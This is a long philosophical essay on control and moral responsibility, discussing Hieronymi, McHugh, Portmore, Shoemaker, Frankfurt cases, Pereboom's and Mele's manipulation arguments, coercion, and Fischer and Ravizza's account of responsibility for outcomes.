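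Beliefs and intentions are also answers to questions. To believe that it is raining is to have settled whether it is raining. The £10,000 bears only on a different question, whether it would be good to have that belief. By settling that question, Priya can at most come to intend to get herself to believe that it is raining.

The same is true of intentions, which is more surprising. Hieronymi imagines someone whose partner is unhappy that he doesn't intend to marry. The partner cares far more about his state of mind than about the legal arrangement, and he would happily have the intention if he never had to go through with the wedding. But he can't form it just to please his partner, because that is only a reason to have the intention, and he can intend to marry only for reasons that he takes to favour marrying.

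Hieronymi doesn't regard this as an unfortunate limit on our powers. If Priya could represent it as raining in order to win the money, her representation wouldn't be a belief, because it would show what she thinks of £10,000 and nothing about her view of the weather. So if people are most basically responsible for their view of what is true and what matters, they can't have discretion over that view.

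She therefore distinguishes two kinds of control over attitudes. We exercise evaluative control over an attitude by settling the question it answers. We exercise managerial control by acting in order to affect the attitude, as we might train a dog. A person can be responsible for one belief in both ways. Suppose you sit on a prize committee that isn't allowed to know who the candidates are, but you stay in a conversation you should have left and learn that candidate four is Jones. We can ask what evidence you have for your answer that candidate four is Jones, and we can also criticise how you managed your beliefs, since you let yourself find out.

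*Making a Difference* (Hieronymi 2011) also uses the model of ordinary objects to explain where Fischer goes wrong. Fischer suspects that determinism would rule out regulative control, and he concedes that we would then not make a certain sort of difference to which future comes about. Hieronymi thinks he should not concede this. The usual argument for the concession would also show that she has no more real control over her own actions than over the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. She finds this absurd, since she knows a good deal about how to direct her future and has no idea how to affect the past.

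She thinks we imagine controlling our lives as we control a piece of furniture, by getting the whole thing into view and then moving it. When we notice that earlier events already account for each of our decisions, including any decision to change our lives, we feel foiled. But she suspects that nothing could count as that kind of control. She draws a comparison with personal identity. Many people first picture a person as an immaterial soul, and if that picture proves hopeless, we should conclude that persons are something else, not that there are no persons.

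Hieronymi admits that she doesn't support the claim that regulative control is an illusion in that paper. Her criticism also doesn't damage guidance control, because Fischer never made responsibility depend on regulative control. In place of regulative control, she describes a kind of autonomy, the ability to bring about effectively what one authentically wants, and says that we control our destinies to the extent that we manage this. This is the street definition with a restriction on which wants count. She then denies that responsibility requires this autonomy, because conformists lack authentic wants and bunglers are ineffective, and neither fact excuses their bad behavior.

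### Which kind of control does responsibility need?

McHugh presents the problem as four claims that can't all be true: (1) there are norms about what we ought to believe, as there are about what we ought to do; (2) if there are such norms, we can be responsible for our beliefs; (3) responsibility for beliefs requires the same kind of control as we have over our actions; and (4) we don't have that kind of control over our beliefs.

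He rejects the third claim and replaces it with a weaker one, that responsibility for beliefs requires an appropriate form of control. The norms for belief mostly require us to follow the evidence, and it would be odd if they applied only to people who could ignore the evidence in exchange for money. He thinks the appropriate form is attitudinal control, which we exercise when we revise an attitude directly for reasons, without first forming an intention to revise it.

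Attitudinal control isn't quite enough for responsibility, because someone can revise her beliefs in response to considerations that aren't reasons. McHugh therefore adds Fischer and Ravizza's conditions that the believer be receptive and reactive to reasons through a mechanism that is her own. A man with a paranoid delusion isn't receptive, because he can't recognise the evidence against it. Someone with a repressed belief that she sincerely disowns but can't give up isn't reactive. McHugh would hold neither of them responsible for the belief in the ordinary way.

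McHugh also argues that attitudinal control is more fundamental than voluntary control. We control an action by reasoning about it, forming an intention and carrying it out, whereas we control beliefs by reasoning with them. If Priya had to form an intention before she could form any attitude, including an intention, she would always need an earlier intention, and her reasoning would never start. McHugh calls a compulsive handwasher's control "shallow" because she washes her hands intentionally and competently, but her view of the reasons has no effect on whether she does. Nora's control over her thefts would be shallow in the same way.

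Portmore reaches a similar conclusion from three premises: people can be directly accountable for attitudes such as beliefs, desires and intentions; they can be accountable only for what is under their control; and they rarely, if ever, have volitional control over such attitudes. He concludes that accountability must require some other kind of control, which he calls rational control.

Portmore supports the first premise with the example of Chen, whose family raised her to believe that the Earth is only a few thousand years old. She is well educated, knows the scientific evidence and can respond to it, but she keeps the belief. Somebody who thinks that only volitional control matters might blame her for an earlier choice, such as not seeking out clear-thinking friends. Portmore rules this out by supposing that the only intentional act that would have rid her of the belief was reading a crank's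 book which claims that the CIA wrote the Bible. She had promised her mother not to read such books, and they are full of dangerous misinformation. So there is nothing she ought to have done earlier to get rid of the belief, yet she still seems to be at fault for ignoring the evidence.

He supports the second premise by considering guilt. He thinks that guilt includes the thought that one deserves to feel this bad, and that nobody deserves to feel bad about something outside her control. A woman with Tourette's syndrome who involuntarily shouts an obscenity may be upset about it, but she shouldn't experience her distress as deserved.

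We have rational control, roughly, over whatever depends in the right way on how we use our capacities to recognise and respond to reasons. Portmore compares a mathematical genius, Albert, who gets an easy problem wrong by overthinking it, with a toddler who also gets it wrong. Albert had the capacity to find the answer but used it badly, whereas the toddler lacked it, so only Albert had rational control over whether he got the problem right.

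These three philosophers all reject volitional control as the standard for attitudes, but they don't all excuse the same people. Hieronymi imagines a chauvinist whose self-esteem depends on pride in being male, and who lives where nobody has ever questioned his attitudes. He couldn't have done better by paying attention and trying harder, but she would still resent his disrespect. She compares moral demands to a hymn, which a composer writes for a typical congregation and doesn't rewrite for the people who sing it badly. Portmore holds that people are blameworthy only if they had the option of doing otherwise, so before blaming the chauvinist he would have to know whether the man had the capacity to see women differently.

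Hieronymi replies to such worries that resentment isn't a penalty. If a woman is unreliable and never had a chance to become reliable, we may pity her, but it isn't unfair to distrust her. The comparison helps only partly, because we also distrust a rotten ladder, and many people think that blame, unlike distrust, involves a claim about what its target deserves. If they are right, Portmore's question about the chauvinist is fair.

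Nora also shows the difference. She steals intentionally, so by Hieronymi's account of intentional action she has settled the question whether to steal, and we can ask for her reasons. Something else would have to excuse her, and Hieronymi calls the role of excuses important and difficult. Evaluative control therefore differs from the ability to respond to reasons, since people can settle questions for terrible reasons, or for none, and be unable to settle them any better.

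Shoemaker (2022), in *Empathic Control?*, argues that anyone who accepts evaluative control because we blame people for their attitudes may have to accept a third kind of control. Suppose three party hosts are each keeping a neighbour awake with their music. The first dislikes her and counts her lost sleep as a reason to make the noise. The second sees her lost sleep as a reason to turn the music down but gives it too little weight. Both have judged badly. The third is enjoying himself so much that her sleep never strikes him as a consideration. He has made no judgement about that reason, but she may be just as entitled to be angry with him.

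Shoemaker says that the third host lacks "reasonish regard": facts about his neighbour's interests don't appear to him even as possible reasons. Nobody can produce such an appearance by willing it or by judging that it would be good to have. It comes from taking up another person's point of view, including her aims and feelings. We have empathic control over the appearance if a normal process of this kind would produce it. A nurse who has no sympathy left after a shift with her patients may have an excuse for not feeling her partner's distress.

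The philosopher Angela Smith would say that the third host's failure does reflect a judgement that his neighbour doesn't matter very much. Shoemaker answers that this stretches "judgement" to include whatever a person cares about, and that a person can go on caring despite a contrary judgement, as a father may go on loving a son who he knows is a serial killer.

Shoemaker's case against Smith is fairly persuasive, but it is less clear that the host has any kind of control. Something either appears to him as a reason or doesn't, and Shoemaker himself calls this a passive state. Shoemaker defends the word "control" by following Fischer and Ravizza's talk of mechanisms, since being receptive to the world is also part of agency. But if a normal process in me is enough for control whenever people criticise me for what it produces, we can no longer use control to decide when the criticism is fair.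 Shoemaker concludes only that if responsibility requires control, we need the empathic kind, and he leaves open the possibility that we should drop the requirement. For the third host, dropping it seems simpler.

### Responsiveness without control

A defender of the street definition can raise this doubt about evaluative control as well. A barometer's needle responds accurately to air pressure, but it doesn't control the pressure or its own position. Priya's belief responds to the rain in much the same way. She may be more complicated than a barometer and able to explain her belief, but on this view she responds to the rain without controlling what she believes.

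Portmore thinks that this begs the question. In ordinary English, he says, to control something is just to manage, regulate or influence it, and we say that a thermostat controls the temperature of an office. But the thermostat is a poor example for his purpose, because it brings something other than itself to a set value, which again fits the model of ordinary objects. A belief that follows the evidence is more like a thermometer, and nobody says that a thermometer controls its reading.

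McHugh and Hieronymi have a stronger answer in the regress argument. Hieronymi argues that if we were passive in forming our intentions, it would be hard to see how we could be active in carrying them out. This seems right, and the barometer comparison doesn't account for it, since Priya weighs evidence, notices that the drops might come from a neighbour's hose, and makes up her mind. Still, the regress shows only that people must be active in some way other than carrying out a prior want. A street theorist can accept this and say that control starts one step later, when there is a want for the world to match.

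Malmgren (2019), in *On fundamental responsibility*, describes an ability that seems to connect the two views. On her account, we have "direct deliberative leverage" over beliefs and intentions, but not over headaches. This means we can bring about a preferred state of mind simply by deliberating, with no further attitude or action in between. By the "preferred" state, Malmgren means only the one that corresponds to the answer we reach. Leverage therefore has the same structure as street control, except that the state we bring about matches our answer rather than what we want. At noon, Priya's preferred state in this sense is believing that it is dry, although she badly wants the other belief.

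Belief may only partly share the structure of street control, in which something can go wrong between the want and the outcome. On Hieronymi's account, settling whether it is raining isn't a separate mental event that causes the belief. McHugh observes that when we have reasons for a belief, we can typically reason straight to it, so there is no execution that could fail, as there is when we throw a dart. He thinks this makes our control over attitudes better in one way than our control over actions. A street theorist will reply that nothing can go wrong because we aren't exercising control at all.

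Much of this disagreement disappears when we describe the cases without the word "control". Everyone can agree that Priya changes her belief in response to evidence but not for money, that she makes up her own mind, and that she could work on her beliefs indirectly with a hypnotist. The remaining question is whether Chen deserves blame for her belief about the Earth even though she couldn't have dropped it at will, and people who agree about everything she can and can't do may still disagree about that.

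Hieronymi would lose little by giving up the word "control". She also calls evaluative control a form of agency, and she explains responsibility by what our answers reveal about us. She would only need another word for our activity in settling questions, to distinguish her view from that of R. E. Hobart, who thought we are responsible for our characters simply because they are ours.

McHugh and Portmore would lose more, because both rely on the premise that responsibility requires control. The premise seems obvious for headaches and involuntary shouts, but people have neither volitional nor rational control over these, so they don't show which kind the premise is about. The handwasher and Chen are better tests, since each has one kind without the other. Most of us would excuse the handwasher and criticise Chen, which favours rational control. A street theorist can reply that we criticise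 Chen only for being foolish, as we might criticise a bad move at chess. Portmore accepts the comparison and thinks that we can deserve to kick ourselves even for swinging at a bad pitch. But this makes his notion of desert much milder than what most people have in mind when they say that blame requires control.

The street theorist also faces a problem about blame if he allows no other sense of "control". On his definition, people control their actions through intentions that they mostly don't control, as the example of the man with the unhappy partner shows. This is consistent. But suppose someone intends to betray a friend and a cancelled train prevents him. As McHugh says, we can rightly blame a person for such an intention even if he never carries it out. The street theorist must either deny this or give up the principle that people are responsible only for what they control.

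## Interveners, manipulators and threats

If people mostly don't control the intentions they act on, someone else might. Philosophers have imagined surgeons, scientists and a goddess who control other people's intentions, and real robbers do something similar by threatening their victims.

### An intervener who never intervenes

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued that a person can be responsible for something he could not have avoided doing. Fischer gives an example of the kind Frankfurt used. Black, a neurosurgeon, removes a tumour from Jones's brain and secretly leaves a device there, which lets a computer monitor how Jones is going to vote. If Jones shows any inclination to vote for Carter, the computer will make him decide to vote for Reagan, and he will do so. But Jones decides on his own to vote for Reagan, so the computer does not intervene.

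On a simple version of the street definition, Jones controls which candidate he votes for only if he would have voted for Carter had he wanted to. Whether he meets this condition depends on what "wanted" means, because the device works on his mind rather than his hand. If it means his first inclination, he lacks control, because he would have voted for Reagan whatever that inclination was. If it means his final decision, he controls his vote as well as anybody does, because the device would have changed his decision too, and his vote would always have matched it. But on that second reading Lehrer was also free to take a red sweet, which is hard to believe.

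Jones has more control on Shepherd's measure because it holds his plan fixed. Suppose he sets out to vote for Reagan in 100 similar circumstances. In 90 of them he goes straight ahead. In the other 10 his pencil drifts towards Carter's name, and without the device he would pull it back 8 times and give in twice. With the device in place, the computer takes over all 10 times. If we leave the device out of his circumstances, his control is 0.98. If we include it, his control is 1.00 if the device's successes count as his and 0.90 if they don't. All three figures are high. On the day, he voted by the route that normally produces his successes, so he exercised control in carrying out his plan, although he couldn't have carried out the opposite one.

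By Dennett's formula, someone controls a thing if he can drive it into whichever state he wants, and Black can do this to Jones. Black wants a vote for Reagan, but if he had preferred Carter he would have programmed the computer differently. So Black controls Jones's vote without doing anything to it. The driver coasting downhill doesn't touch the wheel either, and Frankfurt thought he was guiding the car because he was ready to step in. Black is just as ready, so it seems wrong to say that he has control but doesn't exercise it, like someone sitting beside a radio. Jones's own reasons may fully explain his vote, leaving nothing for Black to explain, but gravity also fully explains why the car rolls, and Frankfurt still thought the driver was guiding it.

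In Fischer's early terminology, where "control" meant the freedom to do otherwise, Jones is "in charge without being in control". In his later terms, Jones has guidance control without regulative control, as Frank does when he plays the banjo with Jerry standing by.

Fischer's example of the car with faulty steering works the same way, except that a fault has no wants. Suppose we replace the fault with an instructor who has a second steering wheel and will turn the car right if the learner doesn't. The learner turns right by herself. For Fischer nothing important has changed, because the instructor, like the fault, does nothing. On the street definition, the instructor now controls the car's direction, whereas before nobody did. This difference would matter a lot if there were a cyclist on the right and the instructor had seen him.

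Fischer and Ravizza do let an outsider make a difference in one case. In one version of their drowning-child example, sharks would have eaten the lazy bystander, John, if he had swum out, so they say that he isn't responsible for failing to save the child. In another version, a man has penned the sharks in and would release them only if John jumped into the water. Here they say that John is responsible, because they set aside the man's threat, which he never carries out, as they set aside Black's. Fischer reports that Carl Ginet sees no difference in John's control between the two cases. Under the street definition, there is also no difference in John's control, since he couldn't have saved the child either way, but the man with the sharks could prevent the rescue.

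Frankfurt's examples prove less about determinism than they may seem to, as Fischer pointed out. Jones can't do otherwise because of something that plays no part in producing his vote. If determinism is true, people can't do otherwise because of the same sequence of events that leads to their actions. So someone who thinks that determinism rules out responsibility can still hold Jones responsible, as long as nothing determined his decision.

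Peter van Inwagen tried to preserve the link between responsibility and the power to do otherwise. In his view, Jones isn't responsible for the fact that he voted for Reagan, because he couldn't have avoided voting for Reagan. But he is responsible for his particular act of voting. He could have avoided that act, because a vote with different causes would have been a different event. Fischer objects that this gives Jones only the possibility of something different happening, not the ability to bring it about on purpose. The street definition supports Fischer. Jones has never heard of the computer, so he can't want it to cause his vote, and a stray inclination towards Carter doesn't amount to wanting that.

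Ginet, David Widerker and Robert Kane raise another objection, about the sign that the computer looks for. If Jones's inclination guarantees his decision, something determined the decision in advance, and Frankfurt's opponents won't agree that Jones is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could have leaned towards Reagan and then chosen Carter before the computer noticed, so he could have done otherwise. Some of Frankfurt's defenders have redesigned the device to meet this objection. On the street definition, an unreliable sign makes Black's control imperfect and leaves Jones with a little control.

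Ishtiyaque Haji grants that responsibility doesn't require the power to do otherwise, but he doubts that the same is true of obligation. If "ought" implies "can", Jones was never obliged to vote for Carter, however bad a choice Reagan was. Fischer replies that a person can have sufficient moral reason to do something he can't do. He is inclined to think that we can blame someone for ignoring such a reason, provided that, for all that person knew, he might have acted on it. A defender of guidance control can therefore give up the claim that Jones ought to have voted for Carter and still criticise his vote.

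### Manipulators

McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* includes an older example, from Richard Taylor, in which the second agent does intervene. A physiologist has wired a man to an instrument with buttons. When the physiologist presses one button, the man wills to raise his hand and it goes up. Another makes him will to squeeze a trigger, and a passer-by falls dead. Taylor thought this was a perfect description of a puppet.

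On the street definition, the man controls his finger, because it moves when he wills it to and would have stayed still if he had willed that. The physiologist also controls it, through the man's will. Most people would say that only the physiologist is in control, and a reason-responsive account explains why. The man's will responds only to the buttons, so no reason to spare the passer-by could have affected it.

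A subtler manipulator could leave a victim's responsiveness to reasons intact. Derk Pereboom uses this possibility to argue that determinism rules out responsibility. By responsibility he means deserving blame simply for what one has done, whatever good the blame might do. He describes four versions of a case in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum thinks about his situation, which makes his reasoning so egoistic that he is certain to decide to kill her. In Case 2, neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him from the start to reason in an often selfish way. In Case 3, strict training at home and in his community gave him the same outlook when he was too young to resist. In Case 4, he had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true.

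In every version, Plum approves of the desire he acts on and could resist it. He also responds to reasons in a sane and stable way, and sometimes lets moral reasons restrain him. The argument runs as follows:

1. Plum is not responsible for killing White in Case 1.
2. Nothing that affects his responsibility changes between Case 1 and Case 2, between Case 2 and Case 3, or between Case 3 and Case 4.
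3. So Plum is not responsible in Case 4, and satisfying all these conditions is not enough for responsibility if determinism is true.

Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, explains how Plum could have guidance control even in Case 1. The neuroscientists calculate that 15 units of egoism will be just enough to make him kill White, and give him that amount. If he had just heard about a pay rise, it would have taken 16, so with 15 he would have let her live. The pay rise isn't an ideal example, because it is hardly a reason not to murder someone, and if good news would have softened Plum, that shows only that he responds to his moods. But Pereboom could easily replace it with a policeman at the door. Plum would then have recognised a sufficient reason to stop and acted on it, through the same kind of deliberation that in fact led him to kill.

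Plum also controls the killing on the street definition in all four cases. White dies because he wants her dead, and she would have lived if he had wanted that. The number of other people in control changes across the cases. In Case 1 the neuroscientists control whether he kills White, because he wouldn't have done it without the button. In Case 2 they can't correct him after making him, but a darts player can't correct a dart after throwing it either. If the neuroscientists programmed him to kill White, they still had a good deal of control over her death. In Case 3 his parents may have wanted a hard-headed son, but presumably they didn't want White to die. In Case 4 only Plum controls the killing.

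One might reject the second premise on these grounds and say that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1 because he is subject to someone else's will. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* examines replies of this kind and notes that manipulation raises similar problems in worlds where determinism is false. Pereboom answers that removing the manipulator's intentions doesn't make Plum responsible. It would be strange to excuse Plum when scientists sent the signal but blame him if radio noise from a thunderstorm had given him the same 15 units.

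Eddy Nahmias suspects that the scientists affect our judgement in a different way. Manipulators usually want to succeed, so we assume they would have turned up the egoism if Plum had been kinder. Pereboom responds by stipulating that their equipment can't produce more than 15 units. On the street definition, this reduces their control over the killing, because they get their way in a narrower range of circumstances. He allows that some people may now be less sure that Plum isn't responsible. If they are, their first reaction probably depended partly on how much control the scientists had, and not only on how Plum came to decide.

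This would also explain why people fear manipulators more than they fear causes. Dennett agrees with Sam Harris's remark that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings, but adds that loving them includes protecting them from would-be puppeteers, which requires keeping one's thoughts private. Black's computer would be useless if it couldn't read Jones's mind. The distant past poses no such threat because it gets no feedback.

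### Does Plum own his reasoning?

Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own, which might help with Plum. In a 2006 reply to Pereboom, Fischer said that Plum is responsible in all four cases, though the source of his motives may mean that he is not blameworthy. Fischer later argued that Plum lacks ownership of the mechanism in Case 1 but not in Case 2, where the scientists do all their work before Plum's life begins.

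Pereboom doubts that ownership can separate the two cases. Disappointing news makes people behave badly, and a disgusting smell makes them judge others more harshly, but nobody says they have stopped using their own practical reasoning. The button similarly makes Plum more selfish for a moment. If a brief outside influence were enough to remove ownership, a man who snapped at his children because his team had lost wouldn't be responsible for it, and Fischer wants responsibility to survive such influences. Pereboom's argument seems right about a single push of the button. It would be less convincing if the scientists produced every step of Plum's thinking, because it would then be hard to find any reasoning that was his own.

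David Zimmerman objects that ownership covers an agent's deliberation but not his values. Even if Plum has taken responsibility for deliberating, the values he deliberates with may not be his. Zimmerman thinks a theory that takes history seriously should address how an agent's values were formed. Fischer replies that responsibility depends on what we do with what we are given, and we needn't have created it ourselves.

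Neal Judisch argues that responsible agents need not meet the requirement. He describes someone who sees himself as responsible, and seems to be, but hasn't taken responsibility in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. This is possible because their third condition requires an agent's view of himself to be based appropriately on the evidence. A woman might think she is a fair target for blame only because a fortune-teller told her so, yet keep her promises, apologise when she breaks one, and weigh reasons as well as her neighbours do. It would be very odd to excuse her because of the fortune-teller. But if Fischer and Ravizza drop the condition to count her as responsible, a surgeon could give Plum the same belief directly, and it would be harder to explain why he doesn't own his reasoning.

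Judisch also finds a conflict with Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility for consequences. They allow us to trace an agent's responsibility now back to what he responsibly did earlier. Suppose Phil, who no longer believes anyone is a fair target for resentment, reached this conclusion by careful reasoning for which he was responsible. His new belief and what he does because of it then seem to be consequences of that reasoning, so it is hard to see how he could have escaped responsibility just by coming to hold that belief.

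Haji, writing with Stefaan Cuypers, is among the philosophers who ask instead whether an agent's attitudes bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life. If a woman slowly becomes ruthless by repeatedly deciding to put her career first, her ruthlessness comes through those capacities, but if somebody implants it while she sleeps, it bypasses them. Haji also objects that Plum's programming in Case 2 gives him the wrong sort of history. Bypassing explains well what is wrong with interfering in an adult's mind, but everyone gets their first values from somewhere, and babies have no such capacities to bypass.

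Alfred Mele's zygote argument exploits this gap. A goddess called Diana, who lives in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. From her complete knowledge of the present and the laws of nature, she works out which zygote she needs to make and puts it together atom by atom in a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie, who has excellent self-control, and who decides after rational deliberation to do the thing that brings about the event. Diana never interferes again. The argument has two premises:

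1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does.
2. Ernie's zygote doesn't differ, in any way that matters to freedom or responsibility, from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out free action and responsibility.

Ernie can satisfy both definitions of control. He gets what he wants because he wants it, and his deliberation responds to reasons and developed in the usual way. On the street definition, Diana also controls what he does, because she would have built a different zygote if she had wanted a different event. But her control does not reduce Ernie's. If a zygote just like his had formed by chance, in a universe otherwise just like his, the resulting man would have lived the same life and made the same decision. Anyone who excuses Ernie but not this twin has to say that Diana's plans matter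 more than everything the two men have in common.

McKenna thinks compatibilists should usually deny the first premise of arguments like these, which he calls taking a hard line. Someone who takes a soft line accepts that the manipulated agent isn't responsible and looks for a difference between him and an ordinary person. This often works, but an opponent can change the example to remove the difference, as Pereboom did with his 15 units.

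McKenna resists Pereboom's first premise by starting from Case 4 and working backwards. In Case 4, Plum is a complete human being who had a normal upbringing and can feel remorse, resentment or pride. Before we have heard any argument, it isn't clear whether determinism excuses him. Pereboom himself says that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next, so it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility in Case 1 either. McKenna claims only to have raised enough doubt about the premise to block the argument, not to have shown that Plum is responsible.

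Pereboom replies that someone who hasn't made up his mind about Case 4 ought to be open to new considerations, and that Case 1 supplies one. McKenna concedes that Case 1 is relevant and favours Pereboom. But he thinks other examples count against Pereboom, such as that of Ann, who watched a parent die slowly during the early, brutal days of chemotherapy. She grew up determined not to waste her life, without having chosen to value life in this way. Ann doesn't think her childhood made her less free, and most people would agree with her. Pereboom admits that having to deny this counts against his view.

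A critic could say that Plum is under someone's control and Ann isn't, because nobody arranged her childhood. Suppose an aunt had deliberately kept Ann at the bedside so that she would learn to value life. We might think the aunt was cruel, but her plan wouldn't make Ann's later choices any less her own. This gives McKenna's position some support, at least for agents whose manipulators shaped them early. Case 1 remains harder to accept because Plum would have let White live if he had stayed as he was a minute earlier.

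### Your money or your life

Kane says we can get other people to do what we want either by covertly shaping their wants or by forcing them to act against their will. He illustrates the first with Walden Two, B. F. Skinner's fictional community, whose members can have whatever they want because their upbringing has taught them to want only what they can have. If the street definition required only getting what one wants, they would count as having perfect control. But if one of them had wanted something the community doesn't provide, she wouldn't have got it, so under the "whichever" clause their control is less than perfect.

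Robbers usually use the second method. Suppose a man with a gun demands Hannah's wallet. She looks at the gun, remembers that the wallet contains only £40, and hands it over. She would have walked on if he had been unarmed.

Hannah has guidance control over handing over the wallet, because she responds promptly to a reason, the threat to her life. This may seem strange, since "he made me do it" is a familiar excuse. A defender of Fischer and Ravizza can say that Hannah needs no excuse, because giving up £40 to save her life was the right thing to do. If the gunman had ordered her to break a stranger's window, or to push the stranger under a train, she would have had the same control over obeying either order. Most people would forgive the broken window much more readily, because it is a much smaller harm to weigh against the threat to her life.

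Some victims of coercion do act wrongly. Fischer's example, which he admits is contentious, is a woman who kills her husband after years of brutal abuse. She is under heavy coercion, but it falls short of compulsion. He thinks it plausible that she is responsible for the killing but not blameworthy. Coercion can also destroy guidance control. If Hannah had been so terrified that she would have thrown her wallet at anybody who spoke to her, even a policeman telling her she was safe, she would no longer have been responding to reasons.

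Reason-responsive accounts allow that the gunman has control over making the threat, but they don't imply that he controls what Hannah does. On the street definition, he largely does control what she does. He gets the wallet because he wants it, and he would have got her watch or her phone instead if he had wanted that. Hannah also has control over handing over the wallet on this definition, because she would have kept it if she had decided to take the risk.

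The definition allows two people to control the same thing. Suppose the gunman gets the wallet from 95 people in 100 when he threatens them, and 99 in 100 would manage to keep their hands closed around it if they chose to. His control over whether a victim hands it over is about 0.95, and the victim's is about 0.99. These figures don't have to add up to 1, because the gunman's control works through the victim's. But each victim has less control over who ends up with the wallet than over whether she hands it over, because the gunman could shoot her and take it.

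Black and the neuroscientists get their way by changing what goes on in someone's head, whereas the gunman changes Hannah's situation and relies on her to respond sensibly. If she were less responsive to reasons, he would have less control over her. He couldn't have made Nora put back the lipstick, because no threat would have stopped her from stealing it. So on a reason-responsive account, the ability that gives people control over their conduct also lets others control them, if those others can supply the reasons.

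The street definition therefore describes the robbery more fully, but it doesn't explain what is special about a threat. If Hannah asks her brother for the salt and he passes it, she too gets what she wants through his responsiveness to reasons. Her control over him is narrower than the gunman's control over her, since he would pass the salt but wouldn't hand over his savings. But a rich employer might get almost anything out of him by offering enough money, and we wouldn't call that robbery. The gunman wrongs Hannah because he takes away an option she was entitled to, keeping both her wallet and her life. And if the £40 had belonged to her employer, we would excuse her for handing it over because a life is worth more than £40, however much control she or the gunman had.

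## Control over outcomes, other people and machines

A reason-responsive account of conduct can explain Hannah's control over handing her wallet to the gunman, but not her control over who ended up with it. Its defenders must add something to it to explain control over outcomes.

### A second stage for outcomes

In *The Inevitable*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) divide the sequence leading to an outcome into two stages. First, a mechanism such as ordinary deliberation produces a bodily movement. Then a process in the outside world leads from the movement to the outcome. The mechanism must be responsive to reasons, and the process must be sensitive to what the agent does. Fischer and Ravizza still required only weak responsiveness at the time, but their account of the process does not depend on that.

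They compare two people who can't prevent an outcome. Sam shoots the mayor for his own reasons, but an implant would have made him do it if he had wavered. Joan knows that Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington, and she uses a weapon that can deflect it to a less populous part of the city but can't keep it off the city altogether. Sam seems responsible for the mayor's death. Joan may be responsible for which part of Washington the missile hits, but surely not for the fact that it hits Washington.

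Simpler accounts get one of these cases wrong. Van Inwagen would say that Sam isn't responsible for the fact that someone shot the mayor, because Sam couldn't have prevented it. Robert Heinaman thinks people are responsible for an outcome if they knowingly and intentionally do something that partly explains it. Sam meets this condition, but Fischer and Ravizza argue that Joan does too. If Sam's pulling the trigger helps to explain why the mayor died, then Joan's deflecting the missile helps to explain why it landed somewhere in Washington.

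Their own definition separates the two cases. Suppose an agent does A through some kind of mechanism, and A causes an outcome C through some kind of process. The sequence is responsive if there is another action, A*, such that:

1. In some possible situation, the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent has a reason to do A*, and she does it.
2. If she did A*, the same kind of process operated, and no new triggering events occurred, then C would not happen.

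A triggering event is one that would start a causal chain leading to C, such as a lightning strike that might start a fire. If Sam had kept his finger off the trigger, his friend Jack would have activated the implant. We leave out the activation because it never happened, so the mayor lives if Sam doesn't shoot. Elizabeth did launch her missile, so we include the launch, and the missile hits Washington whatever Joan does.

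Only the first condition mentions reasons. The second covers what happens after the agent has moved, and Fischer and Ravizza require only that a different movement would have prevented the outcome. They could hardly require responsiveness to reasons here, since physical objects such as bullets can't recognise reasons. Their view therefore contains something like the street definition for the steps between the agent's movement and the outcome.

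The reason-responsive account doesn't contain the whole street definition. Its second condition doesn't mention what the agent wants, and it is met if even one alternative action would have prevented the outcome. Under the street definition, control depends on whether the outcome would have matched the agent's wants, whatever they were, given backup causes like Jack. Sam has little street control over whether the mayor dies, because the mayor would have died even if Sam had leaned towards sparing him. Both views lead to the same conclusion about Joan's case.

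Both views have trouble when two people do the same thing at once. Charlie and Betty independently shoot a president at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed her. Without Charlie's shot, Betty's would still have killed the president, and the definition of a responsive sequence doesn't allow us to set Betty's shot aside, because she really did fire. So Charlie's sequence isn't responsive, and neither is Betty's. Fischer and Ravizza think that both are at least partly responsible, and suggest that in joint cases we might have to set the other shot aside as well. This gives the right answer, but it makes what we set aside depend rather heavily on the answer we want. Brown's *Moral Responsibility and Jointly Determined Consequences* also criticises their argument that responsibility for consequences depends on this kind of responsiveness. On the street definition, neither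 assassin controlled whether the president died, though each exercised control in Shepherd's sense by carrying out a plan to kill her.

Some accounts of failures to act come even closer to the street definition. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) discusses Alison McIntyre's example of a lazy forest ranger who decides not to start a backfire, which would have stopped a forest fire by burning the timber in its path. Suppose that, unknown to him, the petrol has leaked out of his truck and his matches are in a puddle. He isn't responsible for failing to stop the fire, since he couldn't have lit anything. Now suppose that the petrol and matches are fine, but a neurologist would have changed the ranger's mind if he had seriously considered using them. McIntyre thinks he is responsible, because he would have succeeded if he had decided to start the backfire and tried. Randolph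 Clarke proposes a similar condition, which requires that the ranger's decision would have been effective but not that he could have made it. The street definition works the same way if we take "wants" to mean "decides".

Doing nothing and getting the desired outcome isn't enough for control, though. In an example Fischer takes from Carl Ginet, Sue hates the local farmers and believes she could end a drought with a rain dance, so she refuses to dance. The drought continues, as she wants. She doesn't control it on either view, because it would have continued even if she had danced.

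### The red and green button again

John Bishop used the red and green machine to set out an argument he thought was very bad. The argument is that a person whose reasons only make an action probable doesn't control whether she performs it, just as whoever presses the machine's button doesn't control the colour of the flash. Bishop replied that a flash isn't an action. Pressing the button is itself an exercise of direct control, while any control over the flash is indirect, so what is true of the flash needn't be true of the pressing.

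The machine example can also test accounts of control over outcomes. Suppose a green flash releases poisonous gas into an occupied room. The woman knows this, presses the button anyway, and gets green. The machine wouldn't have flashed green if she hadn't pressed the button, so the process was sensitive to her action, and Fischer and Ravizza can hold her responsible for the gas. The street definition still implies that she didn't control the colour.

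Both results seem right. She had no control over which colour came up, but this doesn't excuse her, because she had full control over whether there was any risk of green. The street definition also implies that she had this control if we apply it to the risk, because she could have had a risk of 0 or 0.5, whichever she wanted.

Now suppose that pressing with her left hand makes green come up 60 per cent of the time, and pressing with her right hand does the same for red. She gets the colour she wants 60 times in 100 instead of 50, so she has a little control over it. If we raise the figure to 100 per cent, she has an ordinary switch. Fischer and Ravizza's test gives the same result in every version, because there would have been no green flash without a press.

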